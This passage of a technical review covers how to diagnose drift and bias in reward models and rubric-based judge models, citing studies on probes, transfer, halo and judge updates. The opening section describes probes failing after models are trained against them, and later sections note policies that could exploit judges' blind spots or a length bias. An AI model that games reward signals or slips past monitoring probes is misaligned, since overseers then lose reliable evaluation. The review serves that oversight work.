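The best evidence on frozen and refitted probes comes from policy models, many of them trained against a probe. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model OLMo 3 7B using DPO with a penalty on how much its preference margin depended on a sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A refitted linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly throughout, so the information had moved slightly but was still present.

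In another experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to give fewer harmful answers. When the training signal passed directly through the probe's reading of the hidden states, the harmfulness direction turned by up to 62°. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to around 0.6 within 50 updates and to 0.30 after 400, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still had an AUC of at least 0.83. When the reward instead came from a frozen copy of the model, the direction turned by about 50°, but the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84.

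The angle alone therefore doesn't show whether a probe still works. Fel and colleagues explain that the direction in which a concept moves the hidden states can differ from the direction that best detects it, and that the first can change while the second still works. Reward models normally aren't trained against a probe, so the milder result probably applies better to them.

Ordinary training can still make a frozen probe fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. It restored them with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from the new hidden states to the old ones, fitted without labels. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, so the hidden states had also stretched or sheared. Such a map would help with the head-swapping test, because the early head expects hidden states in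 the old coordinates. But a fully flexible map also undoes any movement of a single factor, so its success shows only that the information is still present.

How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes from early pretraining checkpoints to predict later benchmark performance. One kind of probe, fitted to Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps, still had an AUC of 0.74 at 2.6 million steps. In another model, the AUC of a kind built from small changes to the weights fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

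For entanglement, the most useful angle is the one between two factors' directions at the same checkpoint. This angle stays the same if training rotates the whole space, so if the directions for length and correctness go from 90° apart to 60° apart, the two factors have moved closer together. Fel and colleagues use a related measure, the cosine between the sycophancy direction and the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. In their DPO run, it stayed below 0.097 for the original direction, and they conclude that entanglement was minimal. That value is small, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016, so this result doesn't rule out a weak link.

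When the original linear probe and a refitted one both fail, the information may still be present. Fel and colleagues used LEACE, a concept-erasure method, to remove background information (land or water) at the ninth layer of an image model that distinguished landbirds from waterbirds. There, the original background probe had an AUC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a non-linear probe exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The erasure had made the average hidden states for the two backgrounds equal, but the states still varied in different directions for each background, and later layers made that difference linear again. If this happened at the top layer of a reward model, a head with a hidden layer could still use the factor.

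### Reward models that fail on other datasets

A checkpoint that improves on its own test set may have become worse on other data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in weak-to-strong training, where a small teacher reward model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) learns from the original preference labels and then labels new pairs for a larger student (8 billion). The setup is meant to mimic people supervising models more capable than themselves. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one dataset and tested on all three in its group.

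Let A_w(S, E) be the accuracy of the weak teacher when its training data come from dataset S and its test pairs from dataset E, and let A_m(S, E) be the same for the strong student. For a different target dataset T, the three measures are

raw gain = A_m(S, S) − A_w(S, S),
out-of-distribution gain = A_m(S, T) − A_w(S, T),
net transfer = out-of-distribution gain − max(0, −raw gain).

The last one subtracts any accuracy the student lost on its home dataset. The table shows results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2.

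| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (1B) | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| Ordinary student (8B) | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| Student trained to be more confident | 71.91% | 61.02% | 71.53% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| 8B model trained on the original labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |

The ordinary student scores 1.71 points higher than its teacher on HelpSteer3. It is barely above chance on Anthropic Helpful, although an 8B model trained on that dataset's own labels reaches 72.64%. The more confident student gains 8.06 points over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful but loses 2.12 on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer of 5.94.

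The change of dataset hurts transfer more than the weak labels do. In the bottom row, the large model gets only 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful even with the original HelpSteer3 labels. Across all 24 transfers, ordinary students score an average of 6.37 points below a model trained directly on the target dataset. Le and colleagues attribute 5.22 of these points to the change of dataset and 1.15 to the weak labels.

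ANCHOR, their remedy, discourages the hidden states from drifting. During training, it compares the student's top-layer states with those of a frozen copy of the model from before training, and adds to the loss

λ · average of ‖h − h_ref‖² / d,

where the average runs over the tokens of the response and d is the number of dimensions. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three measures. It doesn't always help. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, it scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, below both its teacher (59.43%) and the ordinary student (59.39%).

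Simpler ways of limiting training gave part of the benefit. In the Llama experiment, stopping early raised the ordinary student's gain over the teacher from 1.46 to 3.80 points on Anthropic Helpful and from 4.80 to 6.26 on UltraFeedback. So an earlier checkpoint of a reward model can transfer better than the final one, although early stopping made transfer worse with Qwen.

### Measuring drift with CKA and CCA

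To check that ANCHOR reduced drift, Le and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training using two standard similarity measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether texts that are close together at one checkpoint are also close together at the other. If the rows of X and Y hold the hidden states of the same texts at two checkpoints, with the averages subtracted, its linear version is

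CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for pairs of directions, one at each checkpoint, along which the texts' positions correlate as strongly as possible, and then averages the correlations. Both measures equal 1 for identical states, and researchers often report one minus the similarity as a distance.

Neither CKA nor CCA can show which factor moved. CKA ignores any rotation of the whole space, and CCA ignores every invertible linear change. For example, hidden states might have two uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, correctness and length, and a head that gives each a weight of 1. If training triples the scale of length without changing the head, a unit of length adds three times as much to the score. CCA similarity stays at exactly 1. CKA falls to 0.78, but it would fall by the same amount if the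 scale of correctness had tripled instead.

In the reward models, hidden states drifted most in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced this drift. They drifted least with λ = 0.01, but accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was then 58.21%, compared with 61.15% at λ = 0.0001. Some drift is part of learning the task, so a large CKA distance between two checkpoints doesn't by itself mean something went wrong.

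Le and colleagues also froze the finished reward models and fitted a linear probe to predict the original HelpSteer3 preferences from their hidden states. The probe was more accurate on ANCHOR's states than on the ordinary student's by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues note that the probe measures preference information as a whole and does not separate factors such as verbosity or refusal. It also probably missed some of that information. On HelpSteer3, it scored 71.07% on the ordinary student's states, while the student's own head, trained on the weaker labels, scored 75.74%. A well-fitted linear probe on the same states the head uses should do at least about as well as the head.

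It is therefore still unclear what the ordinary students learned that failed to transfer. Length bias alone probably doesn't explain this, because the chosen response is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts, response sources and how annotators or models labelled them. Le and colleagues do not claim that drift is the only cause. Probes for separate factors, frozen before training and refitted afterwards, would narrow down the possibilities.

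### Tracking many features at once

Sparse autoencoders could also track factors that nobody has labelled. But when a separate autoencoder is trained on each checkpoint, the order of their features is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the next.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training one autoencoder on hidden states pooled from all checkpoints and using it for every checkpoint. Each feature keeps the same direction, and its drift is

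Δ_f = (mean activation at the last checkpoint) − (mean activation at the first).

Their evidence comes from policies, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained these on maths problems and compared 13 checkpoints. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew mostly tracked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while features for the people, objects and units in the problems shrank. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 steps.

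Adding the directions of the growing features to the original model's hidden states raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%. The trained model reached 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, which means much of the early improvement was in formatting.

For a reward model, comparing a feature's mean activation across checkpoints isn't enough, because the head may change how much the feature affects the score while its activation stays the same. With a linear head, the researcher can track each feature's contribution to the score gap between two answers, as in the earlier breakdown of the mitochondria scores. This contribution is the difference in the feature's activation, which changes with the hidden states, multiplied by the score per unit of activation, which changes with the head. The method can still mislead if the direction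 representing a factor such as confidence changes between checkpoints. The pooled autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each direction, so that one seems to vanish while a new one appears. Testing both features on the same confidence pairs would show that they represent the same factor.

A crosscoder handles movement differently. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the hidden states of two models together and gives each feature one activation but two directions, one per model. The angle between the two directions shows whether the feature has turned, and their lengths show where it matters. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths with

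½ · (1 + (‖d_late‖ − ‖d_early‖) / max(‖d_late‖, ‖d_early‖)),

which is 0 for a feature found only in the earlier model, 0.5 for one equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in the later model.

A value of 1 can be an artefact. The usual sparsity penalty may shrink a weak early direction to zero even though the feature exists in the early model, or the crosscoder may rebuild the early version from other features. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most features that seemed unique to the chat model had one of these problems. Keeping only the strongest activations in each batch, instead of penalising all of them, largely fixed this.

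Crosscoders can also miss small changes, because reconstructing them barely reduces the training loss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that penalises errors in predicting the difference between the two models' hidden states. In ten test cases built by narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model a false fact, this version found features that controlled the new behaviour. A shift in how a reward model treats one factor may be just as narrow, but neither group tested reward models.

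### Following named factors through training

No published study appears to have applied frozen and refitted probes for named factors to successive checkpoints of a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes related future work to monitor unstable features while a policy trains.

Christian and colleagues come closest. They measured scores for agency and communion words every 1,000 steps. Between the first checkpoint and the last, at step 9,578, the Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model did the reverse, raising its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowering them for "accuracy". These changes explain how the gap between the two models narrowed, but because the study measured only scores, the heads may have learned to weigh the same directions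 differently, or the directions for these words may have moved. Christian and colleagues have published their checkpoints, so other researchers could fit the probes to find out.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tracked sycophancy in policies across 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, but dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every model with later training. A single "sycophancy" score would have mixed these two behaviours, so it is worth testing a named factor in more than one way before tracking it.

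### How much varies by chance

The paired test on flipped rankings shows whether this particular model changed between two checkpoints, because both checkpoints come from one run. To find out whether the training data or method caused the change, the researcher has to repeat the run with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting weights of the head. If the data or method was the cause, the same change should appear in most of the repeats.

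Differences between seeds can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models across three seeds and found that some were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

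Ordinary test accuracy doesn't show most of the variation between reward models trained from different seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five small language models that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out preference pairs for summaries and helpful dialogue, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Agreement fell further on responses from a policy trained against one of them. Researchers therefore need to measure seed variation on the conflict pairs themselves, because a baseline from ordinary accuracy would be far too small.

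Reward scores can vary even when only the head is retrained. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained separate linear heads on one frozen Gemma 2B model with the same data, and the heads' scores differed by more than a constant offset. With frozen hidden states, fitting a linear head is a convex problem, so fully trained heads should end up nearly the same when the data are plentiful. Much of the difference may come from stopping training early, as developers usually do with reward models.

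A small example shows how a single run can mislead. Suppose that in five runs, the rescaled reliance on length changes between the first and last checkpoints by +0.30, +0.05, +0.22, −0.04 and +0.17. The average is 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.135, so

t = 0.14 / (0.135 / √5) ≈ 2.3.

With five runs, t must exceed 2.78 to reach the usual 5% level. Someone with only the first run might have found a clear shift in that model and wrongly concluded that the data reliably produce it.

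Three seeds, the most common choice, give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Le and colleagues report standard deviations over three seeds for 216 accuracies. None is above 0.77 points, and about 40% are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, a pattern that independent runs on test sets of different sizes would be very unlikely to produce. Their largest effects, such as ANCHOR's 6.7-point lead over the ordinary student on Anthropic Helpful, would still hold if the true standard deviations were much larger. Differences of less than a point, such as ANCHOR's 0.26-point lead when the Llama models are trained and tested on Anthropic Helpful, may be chance.

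## Diagnosing judge models that score by a written rubric

A judge model that follows a rubric outputs more information than a reward model does. For the short, correct mitochondria answer, it might give 10 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 9 for clarity, and then 8 overall. Researchers can read these scores without fitting a probe. But unless the rubric fixes the weights, they don't know how the separate scores lead to the overall one.

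The rubric's wording and the rating scale, both chosen by developers, can also change the scores while the network stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. When the judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, changing only the rating scale shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers right or wrong, detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although accuracy rarely changed. Accuracy can stay the same if a stricter judge rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

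Rewording a prompt can change whether a judge answers. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items about relevance, while another declined none of them. Dropping the declined items can bias the results, because judges don't decline at random. Suppose a judge scores 75 of 100 answers and passes 45 of them. Its pass rate is 60% on the answers it scored, but the rate for all 100 could be between 45% and 70%.

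Many judges also run only on a company's servers. Users cannot see the hidden states of these closed judges, and the company can change the model behind a name without telling them.

### Halo

Halo is the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence their scores on separate criteria. The term comes from research on human raters. In a judge model, halo is a form of score entanglement because a change in accuracy alone also changes the style score.

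Correlating the criterion scores across many answers overstates halo, because good answers are often good in several ways. Suppose true accuracy and true style each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. A judge adds an independent error with a variance of 0.2 to each score. A judge with halo also adds a shared impression, with a variance of 0.2, to both scores.

| Judge | Correlation between the two scores | Correlation after subtracting the true values |
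|---|---|---|
| Without halo | 0.50 | 0 |
| With halo | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The first column hardly distinguishes the two judges. The second does, but it requires the true values, which researchers usually have to estimate.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for essay scoring, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before the data collection. Twelve judges from four companies scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000 points. Sunkavalli then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying raters:

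log(P(category k) / P(category k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for k.

The model predicts each score from how good the essay is overall, how strict the judge is and how hard the criterion is. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge's residuals on different criteria tend to rise and fall together, something other than the essay's estimated quality is affecting them. Sunkavalli calls the average correlation between these residuals "residual halo".

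The raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with trained people who had scored two sets of English essays. Their residual halo was at most 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges therefore looked about as prone to halo as people, or more so, although the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

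Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same criteria the people had used, and fitted one model to everyone's scores, which reversed the result.

| Essay set | Judges, median (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The matched comparison is fairer, and it gives no good evidence that judge models show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli still considers the question open, partly because this comparison was added after the first result was known.

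The human figures also rose sharply between the two analyses, although the people's scores hadn't changed. A likely reason is that the statistical model estimates only one overall quality for each essay, and with 11 judges in the data, that estimate mostly reflects the judges' shared opinion. If a person thinks an essay is better than the judges do, all of that person's scores for it lie above the predictions, so the residuals correlate. Residual halo therefore mixes halo with ordinary disagreement about how good an essay is, and values from different studies are not comparable.

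Controlled edits avoid this problem because they need no estimate of overall quality. A researcher changes one property of an answer and records how every criterion score moves, as in this invented example:

| Edit | Change in accuracy score | Change in style score |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a factual error | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Make the wording clumsy | −0.8 | −2.5 |

The −1.2 and −0.8 would be close to zero in a judge without halo, provided that each edit really changed only one property.

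### How much of the verdict the rubric explains

Even if the criterion scores are sound, the overall verdict may not follow from them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced schematic adherence to measure this. They regress the overall score o on the criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error.

A second regression adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, the share of variance in the overall score that the criterion scores explain. (The second regression contains the first, so it always fits the same data at least as well.)

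Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
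| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

They conclude that most of the variance in the judges' verdicts has no known cause. Some of it may be harmless, because their prompt tells the judge to decide how much each criterion matters for the task. Imagine a judge that uses only correctness on half the questions and only style on the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a single regression over all the questions gives each a weight of 0.5 and an R² of 0.5, even though the judge followed its instructions every time. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) later used √(1 − R²) as a measure of bias. The judge in this example would score 0.71 on that measure despite being unbiased.

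The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a score from a judge's reply. This happened in 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in the first two test settings, but in 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Fitting the regression separately for each question type and excluding failed replies would show how much of the variance is really unexplained.

High adherence is also ambiguous, because a judge's five criterion scores may predict the overall score perfectly even if they all reflect length. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. By the variance inflation formula given earlier, even with only two criteria, a correlation of 0.93 means that estimating each weight equally precisely takes about 7.4 times as much data as it would if the criteria were uncorrelated. Conciseness was more distinct from the other criteria but had little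 influence on the overall verdict.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings of the models, the R² rose to 1.000. They argue that such ratings hide the uncertainty in the verdicts. The perfect fit is weak evidence for this. The second regression has 21 coefficients and each set contained at most a dozen models, so a perfect fit would be guaranteed if each model had only one rating.

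### When an update changes what a criterion measures

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same ENEM essays. In every pair, the average score shifted by more than chance could explain.

| Update | Shift in average score (of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
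| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.16 |

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' scores would fall by 0.74 standard deviations even if their writing hadn't changed. The correlations barely changed, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't affect a correlation. Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa, a second measure of agreement, would also stay the same. It changed in four of the five pairs, but weighted kappa is partly sensitive to constant shifts, so the change doesn't show that the judges ranked the essays differently.

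An update may also change how the criteria relate to one another. In the last column, residual halo nearly doubled in the Nova pair and fell by more than half in the Llama pair. All the judges ran on one company's platform, so changes in the software around the models may have contributed. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 on the platform during the study.

Psychologists have a name for the property that a judge update can break. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define measurement invariance as the requirement that people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of test scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

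F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution, X the test score, ξ the trait and g the group. Sühr and colleagues apply it to human personality and intelligence tests given to language models. For a judge, X can be the accuracy score, ξ the answer's true accuracy, and g the version of the judge.

In the usual linear model, a judge's score is X = α + λξ + error, where ξ is accuracy. An update that changes only the intercept α makes the judge stricter or more lenient, and adding a constant to its scores corrects this. Adding a constant doesn't correct a change in the loading λ, which measures how strongly the score responds to accuracy.

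Suppose an accuracy score also responds to confidence, with both factors standardised to have mean zero and variance one:

old version: score = 7 + 0.8 · accuracy + 0.2 · confidence,
new version: score = 7 + 0.2 · accuracy + 0.8 · confidence.

Both versions have an average score of 7 and the same spread. But an answer that is one unit above average in accuracy and one unit below average in confidence falls from 7.6 to 6.4, while an answer with the opposite strengths rises from 6.4 to 7.6.

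An ordinary test set could easily miss this. The table leaves out random error and estimates each version's loading from accuracy alone.

| Correlation of accuracy and confidence in the test answers | Old loading on accuracy | New loading on accuracy | Correlation between the two versions' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The two versions look almost the same when accurate answers are usually confident. Conflict pairs, such as a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one, show the difference.

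### Whether judges notice the change that should matter

Most tests of judges make a change that should not affect the verdict, such as reformatting an answer, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two quantities:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same,
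R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

S and R are informative only when read together, because a judge that always gives 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its score after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

They tested whether judge models can tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited claims to widen their scope, for example from one river basin to all river basins, or to strengthen them, for example by deleting "may". Three people compared each original with its edited version without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept an edit only if the majority saw the intended effect. To make the judge models comparable, they asked for graded scores and chose a cut-off for each model that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

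Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the meaningful edits, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, to 9%. The judges responded to wider scope more often than to greater strength (38% versus 26%), and to a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. A policy trained against such a judge would therefore often lose no reward for dropping a justified "may".

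The high S is less reassuring than it looks. The harmless edits included two kinds that lengthened the text, but the annotators disagreed about whether these left the claim unchanged, so Chen and colleagues dropped them. What remained were changes in format, tone and clause order, which say nothing about length bias. Some judges also used only a few of the available grades, so R may miss changes that a finer scale would have recorded. (The abstract also describes how demands for accuracy affect scope and strength, but the results section lists that experiment as not yet run.)

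Agreement with a benchmark's labels is a poor substitute for such tests. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers that use only surface features, such as length and punctuation. The classifiers matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench and 54.7% in RM-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore score well above chance on the first two without assessing content.

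Agreement on overall quality may not extend to the separate criteria. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn et al., 2026) compared 17 small open-weight judges with people on 1,600 news summaries. Judges' and people's estimates of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.37. A rating counted as "hard" if scores lay far from a Rasch model's predictions, and on this measure the correlation between judges and people was only 0.09. Factual consistency with the source was hard for judges in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%. Coherence was hard for judges in 34.8% of cases and for people in 57.3%.

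Some of these "hard" cases may not be hard to judge. Their model also gives each summary a single quality value, so if every judge correctly saw that a well-written summary was factually wrong, the summary's consistency scores would be far from the predictions and count as hard. The result is still a good reason to compare judges with people on each criterion separately.

### Steering the hidden states of a judge

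With an open-weight judge, researchers can also test whether a bias corresponds to a direction in the hidden states. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that left the content unchanged. One cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and another attributed it to GPT-2, an outdated model. Seven judges gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10. On average, unfavourable cues lowered the scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while favourable ones raised them by at most 0.24.

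In three open-weight judges, Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue. They used cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score, and summarised the differences as a direction v. They then changed the hidden state at one layer to

h′ = h + αv

and let the judge finish. Adding v to answers without a cue shifted their scores as the cue itself would have. Subtracting v from answers with a cue brought the scores back close to their original values. A random direction of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect.

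Another control replaced a cue's direction with a different cue's. The effect was then 2 to 2.5 times smaller, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random direction. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence against a single direction that simply lowers or raises the score. The figures suggest that each direction has one part specific to its cue and another shared with the other cues. The shared part may well be a general direction for lower scores, because the researchers had selected cases in which the score changed. Subtracting v from answers that deserve a low score would help settle this, because if their scores also rise, the edit removes justified criticism too.

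Xu and colleagues claim only that moving along these directions is enough to change the score, not that the judges normally rely on them. Some cues, such as the reviewers' opinion, might also deserve weight if a judge cannot check the answer.

The same directions helped predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. On three benchmarks absent from training, a linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read the text without training on the task. A more complex classifier did better on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75). The new benchmarks contained the same kinds of cue as the training data, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect an unfamiliar bias.

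### Scoring one criterion at a time

A judge can score the whole rubric in one reply or receive a separate request for each criterion. Separate requests prevent the first score from influencing later ones. Sunkavalli tried separate requests with six cheaper judges on 125 of the ENEM essays. Five of the six improved, and the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Part of the fall may come from randomness, because separate replies have separate random errors, which lower the correlation between scores. Repeating the test with the sampling temperature at zero would show how much. Separate requests also cannot remove halo completely, since the judge reads the entire essay each time and may form the same overall impression.

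Less halo doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language-model judges on nine sets of human-labelled answers, scoring the criteria both together and in isolation. It compared these judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors were the same in both modes. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria in isolation greatly changed the scores but largely preserved the ranking of the models being judged. Developers who change modes should therefore treat the switch like a version update and not mix the two sets of scores.

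Rao and Callison-Burch's results are also a reason not to use a second judge as the only check on the first. When one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts made the same error. Independent errors would have matched in about 50% of cases.

### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Much less is known about how reinforcement learning affects a judge's criteria. RM-R1's reward of +1 or −1, for example, depends only on its verdict, not on the reasons it gives. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as a judge that assesses accuracy and reaches the labelled verdict 80% of the time.

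Such a reward could even increase halo. The training algorithm makes everything the judge wrote before a rewarded verdict more likely, including any mistaken criterion scores. Suppose the label favours a long, wrong answer, and the judge gives that answer 9 for accuracy before choosing it. Training then reinforces the 9 along with the verdict. Rewarding the criterion scores directly would avoid this, but requires reliable labels for each one.

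No published study appears to have measured halo, schematic adherence or sensitivity to meaningful edits at successive checkpoints during this kind of training. The closest evidence comes from QwQ-32B, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to reason but not specifically to judge. Its schematic adherence rose when it reasoned before judging, but that rise reflects the effect of writing out the reasoning, and the effect of the training is still unknown.

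### A checklist

These checks need only the judge's replies, so they work for closed and open-weight judges alike:

1. Record the model version, the full prompt, the rating scale, the order of the criteria and the temperature. Save every reply, and report refusals separately from replies that software could not read.
2. Reword the rubric several times without changing its meaning, and score the same answers with each wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) provides measures of consistency across prompts and of random error that need no human labels. A judge with a stable bias can still do well on both.
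3. For each criterion, edit answers so that only the named property changes, and record the effect on all the criterion scores. Also make edits that should change nothing, and have people confirm both kinds.
4. Regress the overall score on the criterion scores, separately for each type of question. If the rubric has fixed weights, calculate the total in software instead of asking the judge for it.
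5. Have at least two people score a sample of answers on every criterion, and compare the judge's agreement with theirs.
6. Keep a fixed set of answers and rescore it on a schedule and after every announced update. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts in average score with a probability of at least 86%, but the smallest shift needed about 100. Include conflict pairs, because an unchanged average can hide changed loadings.

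Open-weight judges allow three more:

7. Save a copy of the weights and record the software that runs them, so that the judge cannot change unnoticed.
8. Fit a direction for each suspected factor, with the same controls as for any probe. Add and subtract it, compare the effect with that of random directions and other factors' directions, and record which criterion scores move.
9. If the judge is still in training, run checks 3 and 4 on the same answers at every saved checkpoint, with the prompt unchanged.
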